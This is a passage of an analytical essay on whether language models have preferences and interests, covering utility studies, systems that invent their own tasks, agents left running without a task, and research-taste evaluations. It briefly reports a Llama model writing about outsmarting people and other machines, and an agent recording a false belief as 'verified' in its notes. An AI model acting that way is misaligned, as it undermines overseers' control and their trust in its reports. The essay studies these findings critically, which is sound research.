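The fit improved with model size. The largest models produced cycles, such as preferring x to y, y to z and z to x, in fewer than 1% of sampled triples. Random answers would produce cycles in 25% of triples, because two of the eight possible patterns are cycles. So these models have a ranking of some kind. The ranking could still rest on something superficial, since a program that always chose the shorter sentence would never produce a cycle.

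Open-ended questions are a harder test, because the model has to name its own choice. One question asked the model which painting it would save from a fire at a particular museum. The largest models named the option with their highest utility a little over 60% of the time. The utilities therefore help predict free answers, though the predictions are often wrong.

### Wording and order of options

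The answers may depend on how the researchers ask the question. Mazeika and colleagues found that the order of the options mattered in close cases, where GPT-4o tended to answer "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet "B", whichever outcome carried that letter. They asked every question in both orders and averaged the results, so a model that always answers "A" counts as indifferent. Averaging made the utility function fit better, and they take this as evidence that models express indifference by always choosing the same letter.

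That may be right when the letter alone determines the choice, but averaging can also hide a partial effect. If a model chooses x in every trial when x comes first and in 40% of trials when x comes second, the average is a 70% preference for x, even though the majority choice changes with the order.

The researchers also tested whether wording affected the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, rephrased the question, changed the option labels and placed the question after long programming logs. The utilities correlated highly across all these versions, which is good evidence that the broad ranking is stable in those two models. However, many close comparisons can still be unstable when the correlation across hundreds of outcomes is high. Every version also forced a choice between two options, without letting the model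 answer that they were equal.

These details matter most for the paper's best-known result, that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. The researchers fitted a curve U = a ln N + b to each country, where N is the number of lives. If two countries have the same a, the exchange rate between them is exp((b₁ − b₂)/a). When a model's answers depend little on the number of lives, a is small, and even a slight preference for one country produces a large exchange rate. With a = 0.1, a difference in b of 0.23 gives a rate of ten to one. The preference may be real, but its direction is much more certain than the ten-to-one figure.

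### Where the preferences come from

A stable ranking helps an observer predict a model's choices, which is what the intentional stance requires. It doesn't show whether the preference belongs to the model or to a character it acquired in training. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse harmful requests, so we would expect an aversion to harmful tasks in either case.

Some evidence suggests that the preferences belong to the character the model is playing. When Mazeika and colleagues added a sentence such as "You are Joe Biden" to the prompt, the model's utilities changed with the politician. The utilities of a simulated Bernie Sanders and a simulated Donald Trump had a correlation of only 0.13. The researchers also trained a small Llama model on 10,196 choices made by simulated citizens, and its political preferences moved toward the citizens' preferences, including in situations outside the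 training data.

Asking the model about its preferences isn't enough to establish what they are. *Opus 4.7 Part 3 Model Welfare* argues that Claude Opus 4.7 appeared to have learned to give approved answers about itself. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly asked Anthropic to check its self-reports against evidence of its internal states. thezvi warns in *Mythos 5.1, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5* that such answers might change a great deal in another context. Repeating the task choices under prompts that set up different characters would be a better test.

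Choosing from a list is also much easier than finding a problem, because whoever writes a list of 3,600 tasks has already thought of them and made each one clear enough to start. A model that reliably picks the harder of two tasks may still be unable to come up with either. Even the "free choice" tasks that Claude Opus 4 favoured were on a list. To see what a model does with such freedom, researchers need to let it run without one.

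## Systems built to invent their own tasks

Any list of tasks eventually runs out, so some researchers have built systems that keep producing new ones. A language model proposes a task, an agent attempts it, and the outcome influences the next proposal. The approach grew out of work on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning, where designers reward an agent for exploring or learning rather than for reaching a goal that a person set.

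### Novelty, prediction error and learning progress

To reward exploration, a designer has to express how worthwhile a situation is as a number. Three measures are common.

- Novelty is high when the agent has rarely or never been in a situation before.
- Prediction error is high when what happens differs from what the agent predicted.
- Learning progress is high when the agent's predictions, or its rate of success at a task, are changing quickly.

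The usual example of how rewards for novelty or prediction error go wrong is a television that shows random noise. Suppose an agent exploring a maze finds a screen on which each of 1,000 dots keeps turning black or white at random. The agent will almost never see the same picture twice, so its novelty reward stays high. It also can't predict any dot correctly more than half the time, so its prediction error stays high too. An agent rewarded for either may stay in front of the screen and never see the rest of the maze.

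Learning progress avoids this trap, because the agent doesn't get better at predicting the noise. But it rewards trivial learning as much as important learning. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an agent that keeps learning to arrange silverware in slightly new ways and never tries anything else. Chance can also look like progress, since an agent that succeeds in three of ten attempts and then in five of the next ten may have learned nothing.

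### Voyager

One alternative to these measures is to ask a language model what to try next. *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) did this in Minecraft, a video game with no fixed ending in which players gather materials and make tools. The system works in a loop.

1. GPT-4 receives a description of the agent's surroundings and possessions, along with lists of finished and failed tasks. It proposes the next task, such as making a stone shovel.
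2. GPT-4 writes a program to carry out the task. The prompt includes up to five related programs from a library of earlier successes.
3. The software runs the program and returns any errors or messages, for example that the agent needs two more planks.
4. A separate call to GPT-4 judges whether the agent has completed the task and, if not, suggests a correction. After four failed rounds, the system moves on to another task.
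5. If the program worked, it goes into the library.

GPT-4's weights never change, so the library holds the skills the agent has gained. Within 160 rounds of prompting, Voyager found 63 different items, 3.3 times as many as the systems Wang and colleagues compared it with. Voyager needed an average of 21 rounds to make an iron tool, while a version of AutoGPT that also used GPT-4 needed 135. Only Voyager made a diamond tool, in one of three runs.

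The researchers then removed or replaced parts of the system. Choosing tasks at random cut the number of items by 93%, probably because many tasks are impossible until the agent has the right tools. Removing the check on whether a task was complete cut the number by 73%. Without the library, progress levelled off in the later stages. A sequence of tasks designed by hand also did worse than GPT-4's, since it couldn't adapt to what the agent had found nearby.

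GPT-4's proposals therefore mattered a great deal, but the prompt restricted them heavily. It set the goal of discovering as many diverse things as possible, told GPT-4 to look for rare resources and better materials, and suggested forms such as "Mine", "Craft" and "Kill". It also prohibited building, planting and trading tasks, because the system couldn't see the screen to check whether they were complete. *VoyagerVision* (2025), which describes a successor, notes that the prompt focuses on collecting resources from wood to diamond.

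GPT-4 also knew a lot about Minecraft from its training text, including the well-known progression from wood to stone, iron and diamond. But it sometimes proposed a copper sword, which did not exist in the game. Its main contribution was to adapt this progression to the agent's situation, for instance by suggesting that the agent collect sand and cactus first if it started in a desert.

### Filtering tasks for interest

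OMNI keeps learning progress as a measure and adds a language model to remove trivial tasks. The software tracks two running averages of the agent's success rate at each task, one slower to respond than the other. Learning progress is the gap between them, with extra weight on changes at low success rates. If the faster average is 0.3 and the slower one is 0.1, the gap before weighting is 0.2. The agent usually practises the tasks with the largest gaps.

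The language model takes as input the tasks the agent already does well and labels the others as interesting or boring. The software then multiplies the weight of each boring task by 0.001. Suppose there are 15 interesting tasks and 90 boring ones, all with the same learning progress. Without this reduction, the agent practises a boring task 86% of the time. With it, the boring tasks have a combined weight of 0.09 against 15 for the interesting ones, so the share falls to 0.6%.

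Zhang and colleagues used these numbers of tasks in Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. The 15 interesting tasks came from the game, and the 90 boring ones were repeats, such as collecting several pieces of wood instead of one. They also added 1,023 tasks at which the agent always failed. GPT-3 labelled the tasks. The table gives medians over ten runs, and a task counts as learned if the agent succeeds at least 20% of the time.

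| How the system chose tasks | Interesting tasks learned (of 15) | All tasks learned | Average success on interesting tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 3 | 4 | 10% |
| Learning progress | 9 | 55 | 52% |
| Learning progress and GPT-3's labels | 14 | 82 | 78% |

GPT-3's labels worked almost as well as labels from the researchers. But the researchers had decided in advance that repeats were boring, and the prompt contained examples of which tasks to choose. GPT-3 also handled boring tasks that were combinations of other tasks or the same task in different words. These are all forms of redundancy, which is easier to recognise than a difference in value between two new tasks.

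In another experiment, set in a simulated kitchen, GPT-4 had to propose tasks without a list. When told that the agent could find an apple, a knife and a potato but couldn't pick up the apple, GPT-4 suggested picking up the knife, slicing the potato and finding the coffee machine. The agent learned 13 tasks this way, compared with 2 when it used learning progress to choose among randomly generated tasks. Most random tasks were too hard because they could require meeting up to ten conditions in sequence. This is good evidence that GPT-4 can propose feasible tasks, but weaker evidence that it can identify interesting ones.

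### Inventing the environment as well

In *OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024), language models write the environment as well as the task. The agent is a simulated robot that can move forward or backward, turn, jump or do nothing. A run starts with descriptions of three tasks, such as crossing a bridge.

1. The software picks an earlier task at random and retrieves others like it, including failures. A language model uses these to propose a new task that is learnable and interesting.
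2. A model writes code for the simulated world, the reward and a test of success. If the code doesn't run, the model has up to five attempts to fix it.
3. A model compares the task with the most similar earlier ones and rejects it if it isn't interestingly new.
4. Reinforcement learning trains the robot, starting from a policy that solved a similar task.
5. If the robot fails, a model revises the environment. A task that the robot still can't learn enters the archive as a failure.

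In one run, the robot learned to cross a bridge with gaps and a bridge with moving segments, and the system then combined the two tasks. After the robot failed to push a box to a target on a moving platform, the system left pushing out of later platform tasks.

The system's longest published run had 200 iterations and produced tasks with moving platforms, levers and buttons, none of which were in the starting descriptions. The researchers did not train the robot in this run, because they assumed it would solve every task. They did train it in five shorter runs. In the one they describe in detail, the robot learned 16 tasks and failed at 6, and the system rejected one more as uninteresting. These figures are approximate, because the automatic tests of success agreed with human judges only 72.7% of the time.

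Tasks were less varied when the researchers removed the archive or stopped asking for interesting tasks, although they ran each version only three times for this comparison. Each change also lowered a measure of progress that counts the new tasks the system solves, including only those that a language model rates as interesting. This measure disadvantages the version that was not asked for interesting tasks.

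Intelligent Go-Explore, a system from the same laboratory, provides a more objective test of a model's sense of what is promising. In this system, which Science News' *Can we train AI to be creative?* describes, GPT-4 chose which saved positions in a game to return to and explore further. In a game about collecting coins, the system won 22 of 25 attempts, while four other methods won none. Those methods had no saved positions, so saving positions may explain part of the gain. The goal of the game was also fixed, so GPT-4 chose only where to explore.

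Outside researchers disagreed about how inventive such systems can be. Jakob Foerster of the University of Oxford told Science News that they are not truly open-ended, because their language models learned from human data and no longer change. Julian Togelius of New York University called language models "super normie", but thought this might help them propose tasks that are new but not too new. Faldor and colleagues concede that OMNI-EPIC's environments may resemble ones in the training data, though they searched online and found no matches.

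### A reward for setting problems

In the systems above, the model that proposes tasks learns from them only through the record in its prompt. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a single model trained both to set problems and to solve them. Each problem consists of a program, an input and the resulting output. For example, the program might double a number and add one, so an input of 3 gives 7. The solver sees part of the problem and works out the rest.

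- In deduction, it predicts the output from the program and the input.
- In abduction, it finds an input that makes the program produce a given output.
- In induction, it writes the program from a description and several pairs of inputs and outputs.

Training began with a single program that returns its input unchanged. The model has to propose problems that differ from earlier examples, and software runs each program to find the right answer. The solver then attempts the problem several times. If r is the share of attempts that succeed, the proposer's reward is

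reward = 0 if r = 0 or r = 1, and 1 − r otherwise

A problem's reward is one minus the solver's success rate, except that a problem the solver never solves gets 0. A problem that it always solves therefore also gets 0, while one success in eight attempts gives 0.875 and four in eight give 0.5. Zhao and colleagues say that this favours moderate difficulty, but the reward is highest for problems that the solver rarely solves.

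The small number of attempts makes very hard problems less attractive than this suggests, because the solver will usually fail every time. If its true chance of success is p and it makes n attempts, the average reward is

(1 − p) − (1 − p)ⁿ

where the second term is the chance that all the attempts fail. With eight attempts, the average is 0.07 for p = 0.01, 0.65 for p = 0.25 and 0.50 for p = 0.5. The best problem for the proposer is then one that the solver gets right about a quarter of the time. More attempts would shift the optimum toward harder problems.

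This reward has its own version of the noisy television problem. A program that flips a coin would keep earning a reward because its solve rate would stay at about one half, even though the solver could never improve at it. The researchers therefore ran each program twice and discarded it if the outputs differed. Two coin flips agree half the time, so this check alone would let many such programs through. The software also rejected programs that failed to run or used certain restricted packages.

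Zhao and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter programming model from the Qwen family this way. Its average score on separate tests of coding and mathematics rose from 40.2 to 50.4, 1.8 points above the best comparable model trained on problems people selected. Its mathematics score rose by 15.2 points even though every training problem was a program. A Llama model gained 3.2 points with the method, less than the 4.5 points from training on selected problems. The Llama model occasionally wrote about outsmarting people and other machines, and the researchers conclude that such systems still need oversight.

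The researchers tested the parts of the method on a general-purpose Qwen model of the same size.

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Model before training | 39.8 |
| Full method | 46.8 |
| Proposer prompted but not trained | 45.4 |
| Proposer shown no earlier problems | 43.8 |
| No induction problems | 43.8 |
| Deduction problems only | 43.3 |

Training the proposer added 1.4 of the 7 points gained, so most of the improvement came from practice on problems the model could already write when prompted. Showing it earlier problems, to encourage variety, mattered more than the reward for difficulty. None of these tests replaced the model's programs with ones assembled by simple rules, so they don't establish how much its choice of programs contributed.

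### The daydreaming proposal

All these systems prompt the model to look for something new. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked why language models, despite their broad knowledge, had apparently never produced a major breakthrough or unexpected insight. In *LLM Daydreaming* (2025), Gwern suggests two reasons. One is that a model runs only when prompted, whereas people keep thinking in the background and may connect two unrelated memories while resting. A model may be able to explain such a connection when someone points it out, but it has no chance to find one unprompted. The other is that a model's weights are usually frozen after training, so it can't learn from its own thoughts.

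Gwern proposes a background loop in which software picks two notes at random from a store and a model looks for a non-obvious connection between them. A second prompt asks a model to score the result from 1 to 10 for novelty, coherence and usefulness. The software adds good ideas to the store, where it can pair them with other notes. A store of 1,000 notes contains 499,500 possible pairs, and adding one idea creates another 1,000.

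Most pairs would yield nothing useful, so the search would be expensive. Gwern suggests a ratio of 20 to 1 as a rough upper bound, based on the human brain, and calls the extra cost a "daydreaming tax". Limiting the search to pairs related to a user's work would be cheaper but could miss the most distant pairs, which may be the valuable ones. Few users would pay for this, so Gwern expects companies to run the loop themselves and use the results to train cheaper models.

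One reply to Patel's question is that breakthroughs may already have happened without anyone crediting the model. Someone who pays for a model as a tool has little reason to announce that an idea came from it. The question is also about the models of 2025, so its premise may not hold for later ones.

Even a small error rate in the scoring could fill the store with worthless ideas. Suppose one pair in 10,000 yields a valuable idea, and the critic accepts every valuable idea but also 1% of the worthless ones. The store would then gain about 100 worthless ideas for each valuable one, and all of them would form new pairs. Gwern argues that judging an idea is easier than producing it, but asks whether ideas would need outside review before entering the store. The essay reports no test of the loop.

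If the loop worked, it would show that a model can find connections without a person knowing where to look, which may be enough for practical purposes. The model still wouldn't be noticing them unasked, because the software would be prompting it all the time.

### How much the model chooses

Of the systems researchers have tested, OMNI-EPIC gives the model the most freedom, because the model invents the task, the world and the reward. The designers still chose the robot and the simulator and asked for interesting tasks. In Crafter, the model only labelled tasks that the researchers had written. Voyager falls between the two, with the model mostly choosing subgoals because the prompt already contained the broader goal.

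In Absolute Zero, the model chooses what problems to write, and a formula sets the reward for each one based on its solve rate. One of the model's programs calculated the area of a triangle. A pointless program with the same solve rate would have earned the same reward, so the reward gives the model no incentive to write useful ones.

The ablations show that the model's choices can improve results, especially in Voyager, but not whether those choices reflect the model's preferences or the designers' instructions. To find out, researchers could give several models the same prompt, or give one model prompts with different aims, and compare the resulting tasks. Wang and colleagues replaced GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 only for writing code, so their comparison doesn't show how the two models choose tasks. A stricter test would remove the instruction to generate tasks.

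## Agents left running without a task

Voyager and OMNI prompted a language model to choose tasks, so they don't show what a model does when nobody asks it to choose one. Nachkov and colleagues came closer in *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025), with an agent that proposes its own tasks and keeps notes in files. But Cloos, Norelli and colleagues point out in *Is this machine playing?* (2026) that proposing a task is still a built-in stage of that system. Two other studies left this stage out. One gave agents a memory and a person to write to, and the other gave them a body on a simulated island.

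In both studies, software prompts the model again whenever it stops. The model runs without a task in the sense that the repeated prompt doesn't specify an activity.

### Ten cycles with a memory and an operator

In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) ran six models three times each, for ten cycles per run. In each cycle the model could reason, use its tools and write a closing note to itself, and the next cycle began with the full history. The model couldn't run code, but its tools let it store, search and delete memories and message a human operator, who normally wrote only in reply.

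The system prompt included the sentence "You have no external task and can do what you want." It also described the model as an agent "designed for continuous exploration" that had to choose what to explore. An agent that picked a topic and investigated it was therefore partly following instructions.

Szeider sorted the 18 runs into three patterns.

- In 7 runs the agent set itself a project, such as designing an algorithm or a system for organising knowledge.
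- In 4 runs it experimented on itself, for example by predicting its own next action and checking the prediction.
- In 7 runs it wrote philosophy about its own nature, often about identity, memory and consciousness.

The pattern depended strongly on the model.

| Model | Projects | Experiments on itself | Philosophy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
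| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Szeider ran each model only three times, and the runs may not be fully independent. The temperature was low, between 0 and 0.2, so similar runs are weaker evidence of a fixed tendency than they would be with more randomness. But low temperature can't fully explain the similarity, because Grok 4 ran at 0 and still produced all three patterns.

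Some runs were also hard to classify. One Grok 4 agent built a simulation of emotions with what Szeider calls philosophical undertones, and he classified the run as a project. A Claude Sonnet 4 agent used creative writing to test whether skills transfer, and he classified that run as an experiment by the agent on itself.

### An algorithm inspired by ants

The o3 agent produced the most detailed project. It set out to build a knowledge base and soon chose ant colonies as its subject. Ants mark good routes with a chemical called pheromone, which other ants follow. Programmers have copied this method to search for short paths through a network.

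1. In cycles 3 to 5, the agent considered how such programs fail and proposed a "negative pheromone" that would mark bad routes. It wrote an outline of an algorithm using both kinds.
2. In cycles 6 and 7, it analysed a network with only two routes to find out when the algorithm would settle down and when it would oscillate. It also related negative pheromone to a method for steering reinforcement learning away from dangerous actions.
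3. In cycles 8 and 9, it planned an experiment in a grid world and wrote a Python program for it.
4. In cycle 10, it worked through the program in text, predicted that the new algorithm would fail much less often than a standard one, and found four faults in its own code. It ended with a plan to fix them.

Without being assigned a project, the agent chose the subject, divided the work into stages and kept to it for ten cycles, which is the fourth level of self-direction. The agent's results are much less certain. It couldn't run the experiment, so it made the prediction in the last cycle by imagining it. Szeider calls the algorithm novel but doesn't compare it with earlier ant-inspired methods.

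### The operator's influence

The o3 agents worked almost alone, sending an average of 0.7 messages per run. The GPT-5 agents sent 2.3, Claude Opus 4.1 sent 7.7 and Claude Sonnet 4 sent 8.3. The models that wrote most about themselves therefore tended to receive the most messages from a person.

The operator's replies were short, but some affected what the agents did. When one Gemini 2.5 Pro agent asked about its purpose, the operator answered that the aim was to observe what emerges when an agent is free to investigate. The agent then chose emergence as its first topic. It later predicted that its first action in the next cycle would be to send the operator a message about predictability, but it read its notes about itself instead. It attributed this to an "internal pull" toward its core identity, an explanation the experiment did not test.

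The operator also changed the course of a Claude Opus 4.1 run. The agent had drawn a link between itself and Gödel's theorems in mathematical logic. When the operator questioned this link, the agent conceded that it tended to make connections for aesthetic reasons and turned to scientific theories of consciousness. It later described their exchange as a game, and the operator replied that the game couldn't be infinite, "since I'm mortal". The agent spent its last cycle on the idea that scarcity creates meaning.

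A model's description of itself also depends on the transcript it continues. After the runs, Szeider asked each model to rate its own experience from 1 (none) to 10 (as rich as a human's). Grok 4 gave itself 1 when the history was its own. When it instead continued from the histories of Claude Sonnet 4 agents, it gave itself 9.3 on average. We would expect this from Shanahan and colleagues' role-play account, and it makes such ratings poor evidence about the model itself.

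Anthropic reported a related drift in 2025. When it let two Claude models talk to each other freely, the conversations tended to move toward spiritual themes. Each model's reply is the other's prompt, and no user changes the subject, so even a slight tendency toward a theme can grow with every exchange. Szeider's agents worked in a similar loop, because each cycle began with what they had already written. This feedback could explain why a conversation keeps moving in one direction, but not why that direction is spiritual, which more likely comes from the training text and the character Anthropic trains Claude to adopt.

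### Thirty hours on an island

Szeider's agents could only work with text and interact with an operator. Cloos and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) gave their agents objects to handle but no one to talk to. They ran 13 copies of an agent called Eko for 30 hours each. Eko was built from Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant.

Eko controls a body on a simulated island with platforms of different heights. The highest, the Spire, is too tall to reach with a simple jump. There are also twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. The agent receives the position, size and colour of everything as text, and it can move, jump, stop, pick up, place and throw. The island has no score and no stated goal.

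Every hour, the software restores the island and clears the model's context. Only the agent's files survive, including one about past events and one about knowledge and techniques. Each session starts with the message "Begin", and whenever the agent ends its turn, it receives an automatic message to continue doing whatever it wants. The researchers found the resets helpful because without them the agents became less active after a few hours and often fell into idle loops. The 30 hours of activity therefore depended partly on the scaffold.

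The agents climbed, built towers, laid out patterns, invented sports and tested how objects behave. Eight of the 13 reached the Spire, the first in hour 2 and the last in hour 30. Agent 9 spelled its name in cubes and set up cubes as bowling pins. After accidentally throwing the ring into the ocean, it built a heart as a memorial. Infobae's *Una IA construyó templos y rituales propios tras pasar 30 horas sola* (2026) describes another agent that built a temple with an obelisk and an altar, and a third that announced it would build a henge, then made a structure like Stonehenge. Some agents also rested, answering the request to continue with a single dot.

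### Signs of play

Cloos and colleagues compare this behaviour with accounts of human and animal play by writers such as Johan Huizinga and Gordon Burghardt, and identify four signatures.

- Self-made rules. Agent 1 surrounded a monument with eight cubes and then circled it by jumping from cube to cube without touching the ground.
- Repetition with variation. Agent 12 laid out a figure in each of 25 consecutive sessions, checking its list of earlier figures so that it could choose a new one.
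- Make-believe. Agent 10 arranged the cubes as a clock face and, at 16:00, went to stand at the four o'clock position as the hour hand.
- Activity for its own sake, with goals held lightly. Agent 10 celebrated 50 cycles of juggling two blocks, then noticed that they had taken only 2.4 seconds. A single throw takes about 2.6 seconds to come down, so it had been catching the blocks just after releasing them. It cancelled the record and juggled ten real cycles in 30.7 seconds.

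A language model searched the transcripts of the 13 runs and found 495 episodes with at least one signature. Its instructions required each episode to include visible action on the island and allowed it to report no episodes. But the criteria were broad enough that a new goal the agent set for itself could count as a self-made rule, and changing or abandoning a goal could count as holding it lightly. It is hard to tell from a transcript whether an agent holds its goals lightly or has trouble keeping to them.

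Eunice Yiu, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, was impressed by the behaviour but wanted more evidence of the cognitive functions behind it, according to UNN's *AI agents were left alone without any tasks*, which reports her comments second-hand. In her view, the models may be playing, but the paper doesn't establish that they are. Cloos and colleagues describe their account as behavioural and say they haven't identified the mechanisms inside the model.

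### What the agents learned

After the 30 hours, the researchers gave each agent four goals, with one hour for each. They compared the results with those of 13 copies that had the same model and scaffold but empty memory files.

| Test | After 30 hours | No experience |
|---|---|---|
| Agents that built more than two five-block towers | 8 of 13 | 2 of 13 |
| Average number of objects placed on the Spire | 10.3 | 3.5 |
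| Agents that failed to throw a block onto the Spire from the ground | 3 of 13 | more than half |
| Height of the tallest tower | similar | similar |

The model's weights were the same in both groups, so any advantage had to come from the notes. The researchers confirmed this by erasing every mention of one technique from an agent's files and running the edited and original versions five times each. The island has only enough cubes for two five-block towers, but throwing the rock hard enough produces more cubes. Without its notes on this technique, agent 2 typically built two towers instead of six, while its scores on the other three tests didn't change.

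Notes could also do harm. Agent 7 had recorded that placing blocks was an unreliable way to stack them and that throwing was better. This was false, and erasing the note significantly raised the agent's score on the tallest-tower test. False beliefs may partly explain why the experienced group did no better overall than the inexperienced group on that test, since two experienced agents built towers only four blocks high, lower than any inexperienced agent's tower. Experience may also have made little difference because the task is easy enough to learn within the hour.

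Agent 12 recorded as "verified" that jumping was useless for climbing, and added advice not to waste time on it. The other agents climbed by jumping while moving. Agent 12 never reached a raised platform in its 30 hours or in the tests. Unchecked mistakes also caused the Vending-Bench collapses, but this one persisted through every reset because the agent had written it down.

The erasures are good evidence that specific notes caused specific improvements, though the researchers selected the three agents they edited. The comparison with inexperienced copies is weaker evidence about play, because thirty hours of assigned practice might have produced the same notes or better ones, and the study has no group that practised under instruction. In ČT24's *AI krabi prozkoumávali svůj virtuální svět. Chovali se jako zvídavé děti*, Cloos argues from the gain in competence that Eko's play shares some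 causal mechanisms with human and animal play. The results support the narrower claim that both can lead to learning, but they don't show that the same things cause both kinds of play.

### A throw the designers did not know about

Six of the 13 agents discovered that a block thrown during a jump goes much higher. The researchers hadn't known that their simulator allowed this. Agent 1 worked out the reason in three steps.

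1. A block thrown straight up from the ground had reached a height of 19.55. When the agent threw one 0.2 seconds into a jump, it reached 32.24, about six units more than the agent had predicted.
2. The agent suggested that the block inherits some of the body's upward velocity. The extra height might instead have come from releasing the block higher up, but that would help whether the body was rising or falling.
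3. It then threw a block while falling. The block reached only 16.27, lower than the throw from the ground, as the velocity explanation predicts.

The simulator's code confirms the explanation. It gives a thrown object the velocity

v = s·d + 6u + 0.35·v_body

where s is the chosen speed, d is the direction of the throw, u points straight up with length 1, and v_body is the velocity of the agent's body. A body rising at 10 units per second adds 3.5 to the block's upward speed, and a body falling at that speed subtracts 3.5. Agent 1 found the direction of the effect but never measured the 0.35.

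GPT-5.5 had added the last term, which the designers hadn't asked for, while writing the code for the island, so one language model discovered a detail that another had introduced. The agents couldn't have remembered this detail from training, because the island didn't exist then, but it is ordinary physics that a thrown object keeps some of the thrower's motion. Agent 1's contribution was to notice that a result didn't fit and to design a test that could have proved its explanation wrong.

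With its notes on the technique, agent 1 landed a block on the Spire in about 60 seconds. After the researchers erased the notes, it took 19 minutes. In the other test, however, it placed more objects on the Spire without the notes, probably because it went back to carrying each one there, which was slower per object but more reliable.

Other explanations were less careful. One agent concluded that the ring flew farther than other objects because its shape was more aerodynamic, but the simulator has no air, and the measurements the agent compared weren't comparable.

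### The file that described Eko as curious

These runs are hard to interpret mainly because the prompt described the kind of agent that the researchers then observed. A file named SOUL.md described Eko as a "naturally curious" agent that got bored easily and loved exploring. The system prompt instructed the model to adopt this persona and described it as "a being living in your world". A model that was only playing this role would probably explore the island too.

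Cloos and colleagues tested this with five more agents. They removed SOUL.md and cut their addition to the system prompt to little more than where to find the agent's files and the instructions for controlling its body. They saw no clear difference in the range of activities over 30 hours. This is good evidence that Claude Opus 4.7 doesn't need the persona to keep finding varied things to do.

It is weaker evidence about play. The comparison used a fixed list of activities, such as building a tower or climbing the Spire, which an agent could do without make-believe or self-made rules. The catalogue of play episodes covers only runs that had the SOUL.md file, so it doesn't show whether the four signatures were as common without the file.

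The five agents also kept the memory files, which open with instructions to separate what the agent has verified from what it suspects, and to note what would confirm or refute each hypothesis. Cloos and colleagues present Eko's habit of forming and testing hypotheses as a sign of a scientific attitude, but these instructions may account for part of that habit. A run with blank files would help to settle this.

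Other models did much less with the same persona. The researchers ran five agents with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and five with Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Only one of the GPT-5.5 agents recorded building a tower, none of the Kimi agents recorded a pattern on the ground, and only one of the ten recorded reaching the Spire. The GPT-5.5 agents spent more of their time resting or editing their files than the Claude agents did. In their search for play, the researchers found an average of 15 episodes per run for GPT-5.5, 22 for Kimi K2.6 and 38 for Claude Opus 4.7.

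The persona was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a wide range of activities. The model seems to matter more, although each model ran in its own company's programming assistant, so differences between the assistants may explain part of the gap. Claude Opus 4.7 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 ran in the same assistant, and Opus scored about five times as high as Haiku on each signature over the first ten hours.

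### Interests or habits

Much of what the agents chose to do clearly came from human culture. They spelled words, drew Orion, played bowling, and built memorials and a henge. In Szeider's study, they discussed the Ship of Theseus, an old puzzle about identity. Szeider thinks training on human text is the most plausible explanation for the behaviour he observed.

Cloos and colleagues reply that replaying memorised examples can't be the whole explanation for Eko, because the agents gained knowledge of a new world and later used it. The agents did learn something new, but that doesn't explain why they chose bowling. An agent could set up the pins out of a habit from training and still learn something new about how the rock rolls.

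An activity learned from others can still be an interest, just as an assigned goal can be an agent's own. We normally say someone is interested in an activity if they return to it in different circumstances and will give something up for it.

The two studies offer little evidence that a model's preferences persist across circumstances. GPT-5 started a project in all its runs in Szeider's study, but GPT-5.5 did relatively little on the island. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote philosophy in all three of its runs, while Claude Opus 4.7 climbed and built. The comparison is loose because the model versions and scaffolds differed. Still, a tendency seen in one setting may not appear in another, since an agent with only a notebook and a person to talk to is more likely to reflect on itself than one with a pile of blocks.

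The 13 Claude Opus 4.7 agents started from the same files on the same island but developed different pursuits. This partly meets van Lier and Muñoz-Gil's condition that an agent's behaviour should reflect its own experience. Chance differences in the first hours may have started the divergence, and the agents' notes then sustained it.

Agent 12 shows how hard it is to interpret such a pursuit. It spent most of its 30 hours making pictures out of cubes, including an anchor, a butterfly and a sailboat, but it is unclear whether this reflected an interest in drawing. Its notes contained a false belief about jumping that made climbing seem impossible, which removed one of the main alternatives. They also contained a list of past figures that prompted the next one. The researchers could erase the false belief and see whether the agent still drew. They edited the notes of three other agents, but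 only to measure performance on assigned goals.

The best-supported answer is that training gives models a set of activities and a tendency to start one when they have no task, though this tendency is stronger in some models than in others. Experience stored in notes can then turn one of these activities into a lasting pursuit. Whether that pursuit is an interest in the fuller sense depends on what the agent would give up for it, and neither study required agents to give anything up for an activity. The agents also couldn't end a run, because the software prompted them again whenever they stopped.

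## Judging which research ideas and findings matter

An agent needs research taste to choose its own project well. Taste is hard to test because there is no answer key, so researchers compare a model's judgement with something they can record, such as experts' preferences, authors' plans for their next step, the papers a field later publishes, or citations. A model that does well by one of these standards can do badly by another.

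### Ideas from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from experts

The best-known early evidence comes from *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* by Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) at Stanford University. They recruited 49 researchers in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language. Each researcher wrote a proposal for a new way of prompting language models. An agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote proposals on the same topics, such as reducing bias or improving factual accuracy.

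1. The agent retrieved up to 120 papers on a topic and ranked them by relevance and interest.
2. It wrote 4,000 short ideas for the topic, with a random selection of the top papers in its prompt.
3. Software removed near-duplicates, which left only about 200 ideas.
4. The model compared the remaining ideas in pairs over five rounds, and those with the most wins went to reviewers.

A language model rewrote all the proposals in one style to hide their origin. Then 79 reviewers wrote 298 reviews, scoring the proposals from 1 to 10. The table gives the average scores. For the last column, one of the study's authors picked the best of the agent's ideas by hand.

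| Measure | Experts' ideas | Agent's ideas, model's choice | Agent's ideas, researcher's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 | 5.81 |
| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19 | 5.46 |
| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 |
| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34 |

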